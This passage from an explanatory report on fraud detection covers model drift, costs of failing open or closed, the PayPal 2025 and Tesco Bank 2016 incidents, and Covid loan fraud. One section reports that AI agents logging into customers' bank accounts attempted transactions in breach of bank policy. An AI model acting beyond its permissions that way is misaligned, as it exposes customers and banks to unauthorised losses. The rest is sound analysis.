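The pandemic is not the only possible cause of the old model's decline. The 2018–2019 and 2020–2021 payments came from two datasets that the researchers merged. If the bank had changed how it recorded a feature between them, the effect could look like a change in customer behaviour. Criminals also had two years to change their methods. The study is good evidence that an old model can become nearly useless, but weaker evidence of how much of the decline the pandemic caused.

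The researchers also tried eight anomaly detectors, which learn only what genuine payments look like and flag anything unusual. In principle, these should cope better with new kinds of fraud. Some performed steadily, but very poorly. One detector, ECOD, had a PR-AUC of 0.004 in country A in 2018 and 0.0025 in 2020. Adding it to LightGBM would have helped little, because the frauds that ECOD caught and LightGBM missed made up only 3.3% of all frauds in the test. Anomaly detection also depends on genuine customers behaving as before, and in a crisis they may not.

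Thimonier and colleagues conclude that a bank should retrain LightGBM on new data when it suspects such a shift. This is sensible, but they didn't test it, so their study doesn't show how much performance retraining would restore.

In a fast crisis, retraining comes too late for the first wave because most labels arrive after days or weeks. The labels can also be less accurate than usual. A TSB customer who gave up after hours on hold may not have reported the fraud that day, and a model retrained that week would have learned to treat the stolen payment as genuine. A model trained on surge days also learns that fraud is common, so the bank has to reverse the correction described above when the surge ends, or it will refuse far too many customers. It would be safer to keep the old model running in the background and compare the two on frauds that investigators have confirmed.

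### Criminals who adapt

Fraudsters also change their behaviour deliberately to avoid detection. The French figures include any effect this had between 2018 and 2020, but it can't be separated from the effects of changes in customers or in the data. TSB's figures have a similar problem. Pester told MPs that the bank had tightened its defences against this particular fraud, and that attacks then fell quite quickly from 70 times normal to two or three times. The new defences may have caused the fall, but criminals may also have moved on as TSB's systems recovered.

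A bank can measure evasion as a drop in recall, the share of recently confirmed frauds that it caught. If recall is normally 80%, a fall to 60% among 100 confirmed cases from the past week would be far too large to be chance. The sample must include frauds that the bank blocked and customers later confirmed, because recall would be zero if it contained only frauds that got through.

The bank should measure recall separately for each kind of fraud, since a collapse in one may not show in the total. If a type that makes up 5% of fraud goes from 80% caught to none, overall recall falls by only four points. When recall for one type collapses, an analyst can write a rule to catch that type of fraud until the bank retrains the model. The bank can also require extra confirmation for a first payment to a new recipient, which doesn't depend on the model's score.

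### Scams after the Microsoft outage of November 2026

Criminals can also exploit outages outside the bank. On 12 November 2026 (13 November in Australia), a fault in Microsoft 365 cut off email and other services for businesses around the world. Microsoft attributed it to network changes and ruled out a cyberattack. *Banks warn scammers will exploit Microsoft Friday 13th outage* (Owens, 2026) reports that the bank ING and the association of Australia's customer-owned banks warned customers the same day to expect calls from fake technical support.

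Within days, criminals were exploiting the Microsoft 365 outage by email. *High volume phishing campaign uses Microsoft 365 outage lures* (Jasmin, Armer and Kale, 2026) describes a campaign against organisations in several industries worldwide. *Fake Microsoft 365 Outage Notices Target User Logins* (CyberSec24, 2026) reports that some of the messages quoted Microsoft's real incident number and threatened to delete held email within 24 hours unless the reader clicked a link. On 23 November, ten days after Microsoft had fixed the fault, *Microsoft's Outlook outage didn't take long to become phishing bait* (Endicott, 2026) reported on the fake recovery emails.

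Owens also describes how the outage made honest customers look like scam victims. In New Zealand it disrupted property sales so badly that the Law Society suggested lawyers could temporarily use Gmail, WhatsApp and text messages, and confirm any new contact details by calling a number they already knew. A house buyer might then have received a genuine message from an unfamiliar address about a very large payment, which is also how a scam to redirect such a payment begins.

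A fraud model has little information to work with here. In both cases the customer makes the payment from their usual phone, and for a house purchase the amount is large and the recipient is new. The bank's own systems work normally, so its technical alarms don't go off. A bank that wants to react has to follow news of other companies' outages and decide in advance how to respond, for example by asking customers to confirm the recipient's details by phone before a large first payment.

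### AI agents that log in for customers

Some bank customers now let AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, use their accounts. *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access* (Sunil, October 2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase and other large American banks were restricting these agents for fear of unauthorised transactions and losses. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* adds that banks had detected agents in customers' accounts, and that some agents had attempted transactions in breach of bank policy. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) connects the dispute to questions about login details and permissions.

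Agents are a new source of drift for a fraud model. An agent may log in from a device the bank has never seen, over an unfamiliar connection, and so may a thief with a stolen password. In the earlier log-odds example, a new device adds 3 to a payment's sum and a foreign connection adds 2. An ordinary purchase by a customer's agent with both would score about 13%, so the bank would stop it, because it stops anything above 2%.

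If agents like this made 1% of the genuine payments in the million-payment example, they would add nearly 10,000 false alarms a day, and staff can review only 3,000 cases. The bank could retrain the model to treat new devices and unfamiliar connections as less suspicious, but it would then catch fewer thieves. Blocking agents keeps those signals useful, but it also turns away customers who chose to use an agent.

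A third possibility is for agents to identify themselves, with their own login and a spending limit that the customer sets. The bank could then score them separately from human customers and thieves. It would still need labels for the new category, and some will be hard to assign. For example, if an agent with permission to buy groceries orders something the customer never wanted, the customer may report the payment as fraud, although nobody stole anything.

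## Approve, decline or delay when the fraud check has failed

As long as a bank still has fraud scores, it can respond to a surge, or to an influx of unfamiliar AI agents, by moving thresholds and adding rules. When the main model and every fallback are down, payments arrive without scores. A system that approves these payments fails open, and one that refuses them fails closed. Every payment system does one or the other by default, even if its designers never discussed it.

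### The cost of each mistake

The bank can choose by comparing two expected costs. Let *p* be the probability that a payment is fraudulent, *L* the loss if the bank approves a fraud, and *c* the cost of a false decline, including the lost sale, the phone call and the customer's annoyance. Approving costs *pL* on average, because the bank loses money only if the payment is fraudulent. Declining costs (1 − *p*)*c*, because it does harm only if the payment is genuine. The bank should therefore approve when

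pL < (1 − p)c

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the general principle, which is to pick the option with the lowest expected cost given the probability of each outcome. The break-even probabilities for Pix transfers came from the same comparison. There the model supplied *p* for each transfer. Without a score, the bank knows only the base rate, the share of all payments that are fraudulent. Approving an unchecked payment then makes sense only if

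L < c(1 − p) / p

With *c* at £10, the limit falls quickly as fraud rises:

| Fraud rate | Compared with normal | Limit on *L* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | normal | £9,990 |
| 0.4% | 4 times | £2,490 |
| 1% | 10 times | £990 |
| 7% | 70 times | £133 |

On a normal day there are 999 genuine payments for every fraudulent one. If each false decline costs £10, declining every payment costs £9,990 for each fraud stopped. When 7% of payments are fraudulent, there are only about 13 genuine payments for each fraud, so the cost falls to about £133.

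*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) uses a slightly different rule, in which the bank pays an administrative cost for every transfer it stops, fraudulent or not. In its example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10% chance of being fraud, and stopping it costs €10. Approving it would lose €100 on average, so the bank should stop it even though it is probably genuine. Charging the cost on fraudulent transfers too raises each limit in the table by £10, which makes little difference.

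The bank should use the base rate for that kind of payment. If 2% of transfers above £5,000 to new recipients are fraudulent (an invented figure), their limit is £490, so the bank should not approve them unchecked even when there is no fraud surge.

### How long to fail open

The bank with a million payments a day receives about 41,700 an hour. If its average fraud is £500, an hour without any checks costs:

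| | Normal hour, 0.1% fraud | Surge hour, 7% fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | £21,000 | £1,460,000 |
| Decline everything | £416,000 | £388,000 |

Failing open, which means approving payments without the fraud check, costs about £395,000 less in a normal hour and £1.07 million more in a surge hour. On these figures, it has the lower expected cost as long as the chance that criminals are already exploiting the failure is below 27%. Failing open can therefore be sensible in the first few minutes of a fault that nobody outside the bank can see, when that chance may be small. The chance is much higher a week into a publicised crisis like TSB's.

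The bank may not notice when criminals start to exploit the outage, because it has no fraud scores to count and most labels arrive days later. Criminals can find out that the check is down by trying a few payments. The attack on Tesco Bank in 2016 began with 579 fraudulent payments, and the Financial Conduct Authority describes small test runs of this kind as a common technique. So the bank should decide in advance when it will stop approving unchecked payments, for instance after 30 minutes or once their total value reaches a set amount. Otherwise someone has to make that decision during the outage, with hardly any information about fraud.

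### What the rule leaves out

The limit depends heavily on *c*, the cost of a false decline, which few banks can measure well. At a fraud rate of 7%, the limit is £27 if *c* is £2 and £664 if *c* is £50. *SecureBank* (2025), a design for a banking security system, chose its threshold by counting a missed fraud as 50 times as costly as a false alarm. On its validation data, the system caught 85 frauds, missed 13 and raised 34 false alarms, for a total cost of 34 + 13 × 50 = 684. Approving everything would have cost 98 × 50 = 4,900. The paper describes the ratio of 50 as an assumption for the experiment, not an estimate of banks' real costs. A fixed ratio also gives a £20 fraud the same weight as a £20,000 fraud.

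*c* varies between customers. A shopper with a second card loses a few seconds, while a traveller with one card and a hotel bill may be stranded. If other banks are down too, the second card may not work either. *c* also grows with each refusal, so failing closed for a whole day does more than 24 times the harm of failing closed for an hour.

The loss *L* includes the bank's money but not the victim's distress. One Tesco Bank customer, aged 74, phoned 11 times, believing his life savings were gone. If the bank counted £200 of harm to the victim for every fraud, the normal limit on the amount would fall only slightly, from £9,990 to £9,790. At a 7% fraud rate, the £200 would exceed the entire £133 limit, and the bank should approve nothing unchecked.

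The rule also judges each payment separately, although a thief whose first payment works will make more. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) warns that a system which weighs only the value of each transaction is likely to overlook the early frauds on a stolen card. Those early payments are often small, and the thief learns from an approval that the card works. In the Tesco attack, one customer's account had 22 fraudulent payments totalling £65,000, an average of about £2,950. A payment of that size would have passed the £9,990 limit. The bank should apply its limit to the total that each card or account has spent since the check failed.

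### Between approving and declining

Most systems have other options besides approving and declining. *FraudFox* (2026), a system for screening orders, either passes an order or investigates it. It sets the boundary between the two based on the cost of an investigation, the cost of bothering an honest customer and the loss from a missed fraud, instead of just multiplying the price by the fraud score.

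The same reasoning can compare several actions on a £200 payment that has no score. The figures below assume that:

- an analyst's review always reaches the right answer, and costs £3 plus £2 of annoyance if the customer is genuine
- a hold costs a genuine customer £1 and lasts until the model is back, with its usual recall of 80% and false-alarm rate of 0.2%
- an extra identity check stops 90% of thieves, but also 10% of genuine customers

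| Action | Average cost at 0.1% fraud | Average cost at 7% fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | £0.20 | £14.00 |
| Decline | £9.99 | £9.30 |
| Send to an analyst | £5.00 | £4.86 |
| Hold, then score | £1.06 | £3.75 |
| Ask for an extra identity check | £1.02 | £2.33 |

Approving is the cheapest action on a normal day and the most expensive in a fraud surge. Declining is never the cheapest in this comparison, so a bank that can only approve or decline loses more money in a surge than it would with other options. However, each of those options depends on something that may have failed along with the fraud check.

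**Value limits** need the least information, since a program can apply them using only the payment amount. The bank approves small payments and treats larger ones more strictly, as it does with the preset limits in stand-in processing. The cost rule gives a starting value for the limit. Like the rule for calling spare models, the limit works best on a running total for each customer, and it has to be lower if the system that keeps those totals is down.

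**Holds** suit transfers better than card payments, since a shopper at a till needs an answer within seconds. A hold is useful only if something happens before it expires, such as the model coming back. If the bank in the example declines any payment still unscored when the hold ends, holding is better than declining at once when the model has more than about a 14% chance of returning in time. If held transfers go through by default, as on Pix, holding mostly delays the fraud.

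Held payments also need scoring when the model comes back. Holding all traffic for half an hour at 49 payments a second leaves a backlog of 88,200. A server that can score 100 a second would need about 29 more minutes to clear it while keeping up with new payments.

**Extra identity checks** ask the customer to confirm the payment in the bank's app or enter a code. Under the assumptions above, when a customer passes the check, the chance that a payment from a group with 7% fraud is fraudulent falls to 0.8%, and the limit on *L* rises from £133 to almost £1,200. The check requires a working app or text-message service. It does little against a criminal who has persuaded the real customer to make the payment, because that customer will pass it.

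**Later review** means approving a payment now and scoring it once the model has recovered. It rarely gets the money back from an instant transfer, but it can stop the same thief's next payment. Card payments give the bank more time, because an approval only reduces the customer's available balance. The money leaves the account when the merchant confirms the sale, usually later, and before then the bank can at least keep the fraud off the customer's account.

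At 7% fraud, reviewing a payment is cheaper than approving it if the payment is above £69, but reviewing all of these would give analysts far more than the 3,000 cases they can read in a day. They shouldn't simply take the largest payments, because the bank can always decline those above £133 instead. If every false decline costs £10, reviewing one of these larger payments saves at most £4.44, whether it is for £200 or £20,000. Reviews are worth most where a false decline would do unusual harm, such as when the payment is a company's payroll or the deposit on a house.

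### PayPal, August 2025

In August 2025 the payment company PayPal in effect failed open across Germany, and several German banks responded by failing closed.

PayPal often collects what its German users spend by direct debit, in which the payee's side requests money from the customer's bank under a permission (a mandate) the customer gave earlier. PayPal's filters normally screen these requests before the banks receive them. Shortly before the weekend of 23 and 24 August, the filters failed "completely or for the most part", according to a Süddeutsche Zeitung report summarised in heise online's *Paypal*. Many millions of suspicious debits reached the banks. On Monday 25 August, several banks blocked all PayPal payments, among them Bayerische Landesbank, Hessische Landesbank (Helaba) and DZ Bank, which processes payments for Germany's cooperative banks.

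Süddeutsche Zeitung put the value of the blocked payments at more than €10 billion without naming its sources. A banking source gave Reuters a range from hundreds of millions to billions of euros. Business Recorder's *German banks halted 10 billion euros in PayPal payments on fraud concerns* reports both figures. Heise online later noted that PayPal neither confirmed nor denied the €10 billion. Neither figure is an estimate of the fraud, because a blanket block also stops honest purchases.

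PayPal at first declined to give a cause. About a week later it blamed a "human programming error" that took effect with an update, according to heise online's *Paypal disruptions*. It has not said what kind of filter failed, so the case may have had nothing to do with machine learning, but it is still good evidence of what happens when a fraud check disappears.

KPMG's *Zahlungsdienstleister-Störung* (2026) gives a more detailed account. KPMG doesn't name the company, but the quarter, the country and the €10 billion all match. According to KPMG, the filters were off from Friday evening until Monday morning, and individual debits of up to several hundred million euros went through to the banks. KPMG doesn't explain how it knows this, and it sells the kind of review it recommends. It also describes, but only as a conceivable scenario, how criminals could have discovered the gap with a test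 payment and then submitted debits in bulk.

Its explanation of why the banks reacted late is plausible. Their monitoring covered odd behaviour by individual customers but had no adequate check for sudden jumps in volume from one submitter or for absurdly large consumer debits. Many of the systems also run in batches on working days, and nobody reviews the alerts at weekends. A bank can add both missing checks as simple rules, comparing each submitter's total with its usual total for that day of the week and holding any consumer debit above, say, €50,000. Neither rule needs a model or outside data, so both should keep working when more elaborate checks fail. KPMG also recommends duplicating critical filters so that a second one takes over if the first fails.

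The cost rule suggests that a blanket block was probably too strict for small debits. If wrongly refusing a €50 debit costs €10, refusal makes sense only when more than one debit in six is fraudulent. The banks didn't know the true share, and a few very large debits could have caused heavy losses, so it made sense to stop the large ones. They could perhaps have let small ones through, or held all of them for a day, since no shopper waits at a till for a direct debit to be processed. KPMG and the press describe only blanket blocks.

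The refusals caused further problems. PayPal's system treated a blocked debit as a sign that the customer lacked money, and showed a negative balance and a notice that it would try to collect again. Helaba had payments checked by hand to avoid booking any twice, and the retailer Otto suspended PayPal as a payment method (heise online's *Paypal payment blocks have a lasting effect*). heise online's *Paypal problems still not over* adds that PayPal asked customers not to phone because its lines were so busy, and that criminals were exploiting the confusion to try to steal login details.

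The disruption lasted several hours on the Monday for savings bank customers, and their payments were normal again from Tuesday morning, according to the German savings banks' association in *PayPal glitch leads to banks blocking billions in direct debits*. Dealing with the consequences took much longer. More and Kraemer (2025) reported that Friday, in *PayPal says it is working with German banks after widespread payment disruption*, that PayPal had promised to pay every legitimate merchant in full. PayPal told heise online that the problem had affected fewer than 5% of its roughly 30 million German users, or up to 1.5 million people, and gave each of them €10. Those payments alone would cost up to €15 million.

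The investment research firm Zacks reports that PayPal's transaction losses were 50% higher in that quarter than a year earlier. Higher losses, mainly from the August disruption, took 1.5 percentage points off the growth in its transaction margin, which still rose by 7%. PayPal said in its *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025) that the margin was at or above the top of its forecast range. PayPal could afford the losses from its own failure, even though the failure halted payments across a country, and this may weaken its incentive to pay for a duplicate filter.

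### Tesco Bank, November 2016

Tesco Bank, then owned by the British supermarket chain, had a working fraud system when criminals attacked its debit cards in November 2016, but its emergency measures failed. The Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank in 2018 and published a notice that gives the times of events almost to the minute.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday 02:00 | Attackers send 579 fraudulent payments |
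| 04:00 | The fraud system starts texting customers and asking them to call |
| 08:25 | Staff email the fraud strategy team, whose inbox nobody reads at weekends |
| 23:00 | A manager phones the on-call fraud analyst |
| Sunday 01:45 | The team switches on a rule to block the payments |
| 07:00 | The team discovers that the rule isn't working |
| 15:00 | The bank starts its crisis procedures |
| Monday 00:59 | Outside experts find out why some payments still get through |
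| 03:35 | The bank blocks all online and contactless debit card payments |

The attackers had most likely used a program to generate valid card numbers. Tesco Bank made this easier because it had issued thousands of cards with consecutive numbers and accepted any future expiry date, not only the correct one. Nearly all the money went through an old type of contactless payment that used the data from a card's magnetic stripe and had no limit on the value or number of payments.

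Tesco Bank had never intended its debit cards to be used for such payments, and their chips could not produce them. Under the cost rule, the bank should have refused them all, since essentially every one was fraudulent and refusing them would not have harmed honest customers. Visa had warned its members about this type of fraud on 4 November 2015, a year and a day before the attack. The bank responded immediately by blocking the payments on its credit cards, but not on its debit cards.

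The alarm took 21 hours to reach someone who could change the rules. The written procedure was to phone the on-call analyst, but staff sent emails instead. When another team tried to declare a top-level incident that evening, the service desk refused because the problem wasn't an IT matter. The rota then turned out to have the wrong phone number for the manager on duty.

Meanwhile, the automatic texts were creating a second problem, because the system had no cap on the number it sent and didn't warn the analysts that it was sending so many. On the Sunday, customers called the fraud line 3,887 times, against a forecast of 61, and gave up on about 94% of those calls. The bank switched the texts off at 09:00 that day. An identity check that needs a phone conversation stops working during the kind of attack it is needed for. A text that customers could answer with "yes" or "no" would have put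 less strain on the staff.

The blocking rule was meant to stop these payments when they came from Brazil, where most of them originated. The team entered the euro's currency code in the country code field, so the rule stopped none of the payments from Brazil. Nobody monitored the rule, and the team, who were working remotely, learned that the Brazilian payments had increased only when they met at the bank's Glasgow offices at 07:00. They needed almost four more hours to find the mistake and rewrite the rule.

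Even the corrected rule missed some of the fraud. The bank had set up its fraud system by account instead of by card, so any payment on the 19,240 cards it had already replaced as lost, stolen or expired bypassed the system. Routinely comparing approved payments with scored ones could have exposed the gap long before the attack.

The attackers took £2.26 million over about two days. At the Monday peak of 80,000 attempted frauds, the bank's systems were blocking about 90%, so about 8,000 still got through. The bank delayed posting most of the payments, so although 8,261 customers saw their available balance fall, it debited only 34 accounts, by £1,830 in total. The bank's own net loss was £700,000, and it was fined £16.4 million, more than 20 times as much.

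The partial block that finally stopped the attack lasted 13 hours and 35 minutes. Customers could still pay by chip and PIN, withdraw cash and bank online. At their average pace, the attackers would have taken about another £620,000 in that time. If each false decline cost £10, the block was worthwhile as long as it refused fewer than 62,000 genuine payments, or about one for every two accounts. Based on the bank's net loss instead of the sum stolen, the break-even point is about 19,000 payments, or one for every seven accounts. The decision was probably right, but not by a huge margin.

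The block was also slow, taking effect about four hours after managers decided on it at 23:30 on Sunday. A bank that had built the same block in advance as a switch could have turned it on within minutes.

### Testing an emergency rule

An emergency rule changes live software and is often written at night by people under pressure, so it should get at least the tests that an ordinary change gets. A hurried change can fail to repair a broken fraud check, and it can also break a working one, since PayPal's failure began with a faulty update.

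The quickest way to test a new rule is to run it on the last few hours of payments before switching it on. This would have exposed the error in Tesco Bank's rule within a few minutes, because the rule would have matched none of the known frauds. The test also shows how many genuine payments the rule would have refused, which is needed for the cost comparison. A second person should also read the rule, because a mistake such as a currency code in a country field is much easier to spot in someone else's work.

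To check that the rule works in the live system, which past payments can't show, the bank can send made-up payments that the rule should refuse, including one on a replaced card. It should then count matches from the first minute. By 22:00 on the Saturday, attempted frauds at Tesco Bank had reached 46,000. If that was the total for the first 20 hours, the average was about 380 every ten minutes. Most came from Brazil, so a working rule should have matched well over 100 in its first ten minutes. If the team had seen a count of zero, they would have known by 02:00, instead of 07:00, that the rule wasn't working.

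Counting matches is not enough, because the corrected rule had many matches while other fraud continued. The bank also has to look for what the suspicious payments it is still approving have in common.

A bank can write and test many emergency rules in advance, such as blocks on each country, payment type and sales channel, and let the on-call analyst switch them on without a meeting. It should also prepare the settings for failing open or closed, with a lower value limit for outages that the public knows about. Each rule should expire automatically unless someone renews it. Otherwise, a block on payments from Brazil would keep refusing customers on holiday there long after the attack had ended, and the bank might find out only when they complained.

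## Fraud checks on loan applications under stress

A lender whose fraud checks stop working can usually delay its loans, because most applicants can wait a day for the money. It can even approve a loan at once and hold back the money until the checks are working again. If it pays out a fraudulent loan instead, it may never learn that fraud caused the loss.

### Kinds of application fraud

Application fraud means lying to obtain a loan or an account. Some applicants use a stolen identity, and the victim then receives the demands for repayment. Others invent a person, often by mixing real and made-up details, which leaves no victim to report the fraud. Many apply under their own names but overstate their income. Some give their true name and income but never intend to repay. This last kind is the hardest to prove because the only false statement in the application is the promise to repay.

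Real cases often combine these. *Boris Johnson’s government was warned a Covid loan scheme was vulnerable* (Ross and Kehoe, 2026) describes Steven Brookes, a Cornish businessman banned from running companies, who obtained six government-backed loans worth £300,000 during the Covid-19 pandemic. He applied in his wife's name without her consent and overstated the companies' turnover each time. He spent the money on school fees, an Audi and a trip to Disneyland, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2026.

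### When a data source is down

Lenders rely heavily on three outside sources. A credit bureau collects lenders' records of who has borrowed and repaid. An identity service checks whether a name, birth date and address belong to a real person, and whether the applicant is that person. Bank-account data, which the applicant agrees to share, shows wages arriving and bills going out.

| Source that is down | What the lender can't see | What it can still check |
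|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | Other debts, past defaults, how long the person has had credit | Identity, and income from account data |
| Identity service | Whether the applicant is the person named | Whether the bureau has a long-standing file with the same details, and whether the account receiving the loan is in the same name |
| Bank-account data | Actual income and spending | Identity, debts, and payslips that the applicant may have forged |

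All three outages matter less for existing customers, because the lender has its own record of their accounts. Fallback models help here too, but a model trained without bureau data can't detect that an applicant borrowed from five other lenders the same morning.

A bureau may also have no file on an applicant, which is different from not answering. *Default, Fraud, and Fraud Classification in UK COVID-19 Loan Schemes* (Wilson and Kacer, 2026) studied about a million government-backed loans to British companies. Companies without a credit score had eight times the odds of a default that the lender classed as fraud, compared with similar companies that had one. A lender's model should learn this pattern. But if the software records a missing file and a bureau outage in the same way, an outage would raise the model's estimate of an applicant's fraud risk from 2% to 14%, and the lender would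 turn away honest people until the bureau recovers.

Losing the credit score may harm fraud detection less than it harms ordinary lending decisions. Wilson and Kacer found that some fraudsters had good credit. In their results, a company whose estimated probability of default was ten percentage points higher had about 40% higher odds of becoming insolvent, but only 30% higher odds of a default classed as fraud.

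When the identity service is down, whether a lender should wait for it before paying out loans depends on how many honest applicants would go elsewhere. Suppose the lender earns £1,000 on a genuine £10,000 loan and loses the full £10,000 on a fraudulent one, and the service normally stops frauds that make up 1% of applications. Paying out without it costs an average of £100 per application. If a day's delay drives away 5% of genuine applicants, waiting costs about £50 per application, so the lender should wait. If the outage lasts three days and 20% leave, waiting costs about £200, and it would be better to pay existing customers and hold the money only for new ones.

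The 1% may not hold for long, though. Fraudsters can apply to many lenders at once, so a lender that keeps paying out loans without fraud checks while its competitors pause is likely to attract more of them.

### Early default as a stand-in for fraud

Cardholders can report strange charges, but a loan to an invented person has no real customer to report the fraud. The lender sees only a borrower who has stopped paying, and may write the loan off as an ordinary bad debt. Lenders therefore often treat early default, such as missing one of the first few payments, as a sign of fraud, reasoning that an honest borrower can usually manage at least a few payments.

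Using early default as a label for fraud wrongly includes some honest borrowers and misses some fraudsters. Suppose 100 of 10,000 loans are fraudulent, and 60 of those borrowers stop paying within three months. Another 99 borrowers, 1% of the honest ones, also stop paying because they lose a job or fall ill. The label then covers 159 loans, of which 38% are fraudulent. It misses the 40 fraudsters who made some payments first, perhaps to qualify for a larger loan. If a recession triples early default among honest borrowers, the label covers 357 loans, of which only 17% are fraudulent. A model trained on these labels would mostly learn to recognise honest people in financial difficulty, and would then reject their applications as suspected fraud.

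Whether a default counts as early can also depend on how long the lender waits before enforcing a troubled loan. Wilson and Kacer found that loans from challenger banks, the newer rivals of the big high-street banks, defaulted about 30% sooner than the big banks' loans. They suggest that some of these early defaults were unrecorded fraud, and that big banks may carry a troubled loan for six to twelve months before enforcing it, while challengers wait only one or two.

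Labels that staff assign are no more consistent. Among loans that defaulted, the big banks classed 9.4% as fraud, challenger banks 5.7%, and fintechs, which lend mainly online through their own software, 3.2%. The gap between big banks and challengers widened when Wilson and Kacer allowed for differences between borrowers. Assuming that the big banks' practice is the right benchmark, they estimate that challengers left about 2,500 frauds worth £70 million unlabelled. Their model predicted a fraud rate of 8.0% for the big banks' own defaults, against an actual 9.4%, so it can be wrong by more than a percentage point, but the challengers' shortfall was about six points.

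A more direct test used 1,904 loans, worth £76 million, to companies that could not have qualified. Of these companies, 1,122 had legally ceased to exist before the pandemic, and 782 were formed only after the government announced the loans. None of the loans was repaid. The big banks classed 14% of theirs as fraud, and the challengers 1.4%. The challengers' figure is imprecise because they made only £3.5 million of these loans. That is about 90 loans at the average size, of which roughly one was classed as fraud. At the big banks' rate there would have been about 12, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. But even the big banks recorded 86% of their loans to these companies as something other than fraud, so a model trained on either group's labels would learn to treat most such loans as ordinary credit risks.

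### The Bounce Back Loan Scheme

Most of the loans in that study came from the UK's Bounce Back Loan Scheme, which opened on 4 May 2020. A business could borrow up to £50,000 or a quarter of its annual turnover, whichever was lower, and the government guaranteed the whole loan. Applicants stated their own turnover. The government told lenders not to assess credit and to make only basic checks for fraud and money laundering. The money usually arrived within a day or two.

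The rule made it especially profitable to overstate turnover. A business with a turnover of £40,000 could borrow £10,000, but if it claimed a turnover of £200,000, it could borrow £50,000. Lenders did not have to ask for evidence, and they couldn't look the figure up because small companies don't have to publish a profit and loss account.

The government knew about the risk. Ross and Kehoe quote a letter in which the head of the British Business Bank, the state-owned bank that ran the scheme, told the business secretary that the scheme was "vulnerable to abuse by individuals and by participants in organised crime". A minister formally ordered officials to proceed anyway.

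The choice was meant to keep businesses from closing. An official evaluation that Wilson and Kacer cite estimated that, without the pandemic loan schemes, between 158,000 and 669,000 of the borrowers could have closed permanently by the end of 2022. It put the schemes' benefits at 3.8 times their costs. The losses are not evidence that fraud models failed, because lenders in effect failed open for almost a year at the government's request.

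Speed at the launch doesn't explain why the missing checks took so long to arrive. HM Treasury's *Pursuing Recoveries and Preventing Reoccurrence* (2025), the final report of Tom Hayhoe, the government's Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner, gives the dates:

| Date in 2020 | Step |
|---|---|
| 4 May | The scheme opens |
| 2 June | Banks can check for repeat loans through Cifas, a shared fraud database |
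| 25 June | The government makes this check mandatory, but lenders' contracts don't require it |
| July | Lenders get a flag for inactive companies, after paying out 69% of the money |
| October | Officials begin a full assessment of the fraud risk |

Lenders had already lent about £32 billion by the time they could see which companies were inactive. The British Business Bank estimated that up to 2.3% of approved applications, or about 34,500, were repeat loans. Early defaults could not have alerted lenders to fraud before the scheme closed to new applicants after 11 months, because borrowers owed no repayments in their first year.

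Simple checks would have stopped only some of the fraud. The £76 million lent to companies that could not have qualified is less than 3% of the scheme's estimated losses to fraud and error. Overstated turnover is harder to detect because the lender needs tax records or bank-account data to check it. According to the UK government's *Government Response to the Final Report of the Covid Counter Fraud Commissioner* (2026), small companies will have to file profit and loss accounts from April 2028, later than first planned, but will be able to keep them off the public register. Lenders will therefore still be unable to look up every applicant's turnover.

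The Coronavirus Business Interruption Loan Scheme, a parallel scheme for larger loans, gives some idea of what checks can achieve. It guaranteed 80% of each loan, and lenders had to judge whether the business was viable. By September 2025, 4% of its lending by value was in default or arrears or had led to a claim on the guarantee, compared with 27% for Bounce Back Loans. Wilson and Kacer found that the odds of a default classed as fraud were about 160 times higher for Bounce Back Loans, after allowing for loan size, the borrower's credit score and other differences. The ratio doesn't show how much of the gap came from detecting fraud and how much from deterring it, since a fraudster who could choose would naturally pick the scheme without viability checks. The checks also meant that approval took several weeks on average and that lenders rejected many applicants.

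Wilson and Kacer's statistical model rated a loan classed as fraud as riskier than one that wasn't about 82% of the time. This suggests that ordinary warning signs, such as a large loan relative to turnover, still worked in the crisis. But the 82% figure overstates what a lender could have achieved, because some of the accuracy comes from telling the two schemes apart and because the model used whether the borrower later asked for more time to repay, which wasn't known when the lender made its decision.

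### How much of it was fraud

Official and press figures for Bounce Back Loans range from £1.6 billion to £11.9 billion, partly because they measure different things.

| Amount | What it measures |
|---|---|
| £4.9 billion | Officials' estimate of fraudulent loans in March 2021, not counting larger loans obtained by overstating turnover |
| Up to £2.8 billion | Losses to fraud and error, as estimated in late 2025 |
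| £1.9 billion | Loans that lenders have reported as suspected fraud |
| £1.6 billion | What the government has paid lenders under the guarantee for those reported loans |
| £11.9 billion | Total cost to taxpayers by December 2026, including loans to honest businesses that failed |

The March 2021 estimate comes from the National Audit Office's *The Bounce Back Loan Scheme*, which called it highly uncertain. The £1.9 billion figure depends on lenders' own labels, and the guarantee gave lenders little reason to look for fraud because they could claim the money either way. MPs criticised this lack of incentive in 2025, as The Independent reported.

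The true total is probably higher than lenders' reports suggest, but nobody knows by how much. Mark Cheeseman of the Public Sector Fraud Authority told the Public Accounts Committee at a July hearing that the official estimates for Covid spending had left some kinds of fraud unmeasured (transcript, *Work of the COVID Counter-Fraud Commissioner*, 2026). Loans obtained by fraud and then repaid also drop out of the total. Hayhoe told the committee he could give a lower limit for the fraud but would struggle to give an upper one.

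Across all Covid schemes, the government has so far recovered £1.8 billion of an estimated £10.9 billion lost to fraud and error. One of the more productive measures for loans was to stop about 250,000 companies with outstanding loans from closing down. Some 70,000 of them then repaid or withdrew their applications to close, and HM Treasury estimates that the measure may have protected £0.9 billion. By comparison, criminal cases over Covid loans had succeeded against 86 people by March 2026.

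### The Paycheck Protection Program

The United States lent about $790 billion through the Paycheck Protection Program, which helped small businesses keep paying their staff. The government bore the losses, and lenders earned a fee for each loan. Fintechs made fewer than 10% of the loans in the first round in April 2020 and more than 70% by the end of April 2021.

Griffin, Kruger and Mahajan (2021), in *Did FinTech Lenders Facilitate PPP Fraud?*, had no confirmed fraud labels for most of these loans, so they searched public records for four red flags:

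- a company that didn't appear in any state's business register
- several loans to businesses at one home address
- unusually high pay per employee for the industry and area
- a very different number of jobs in the same business's application to another relief programme

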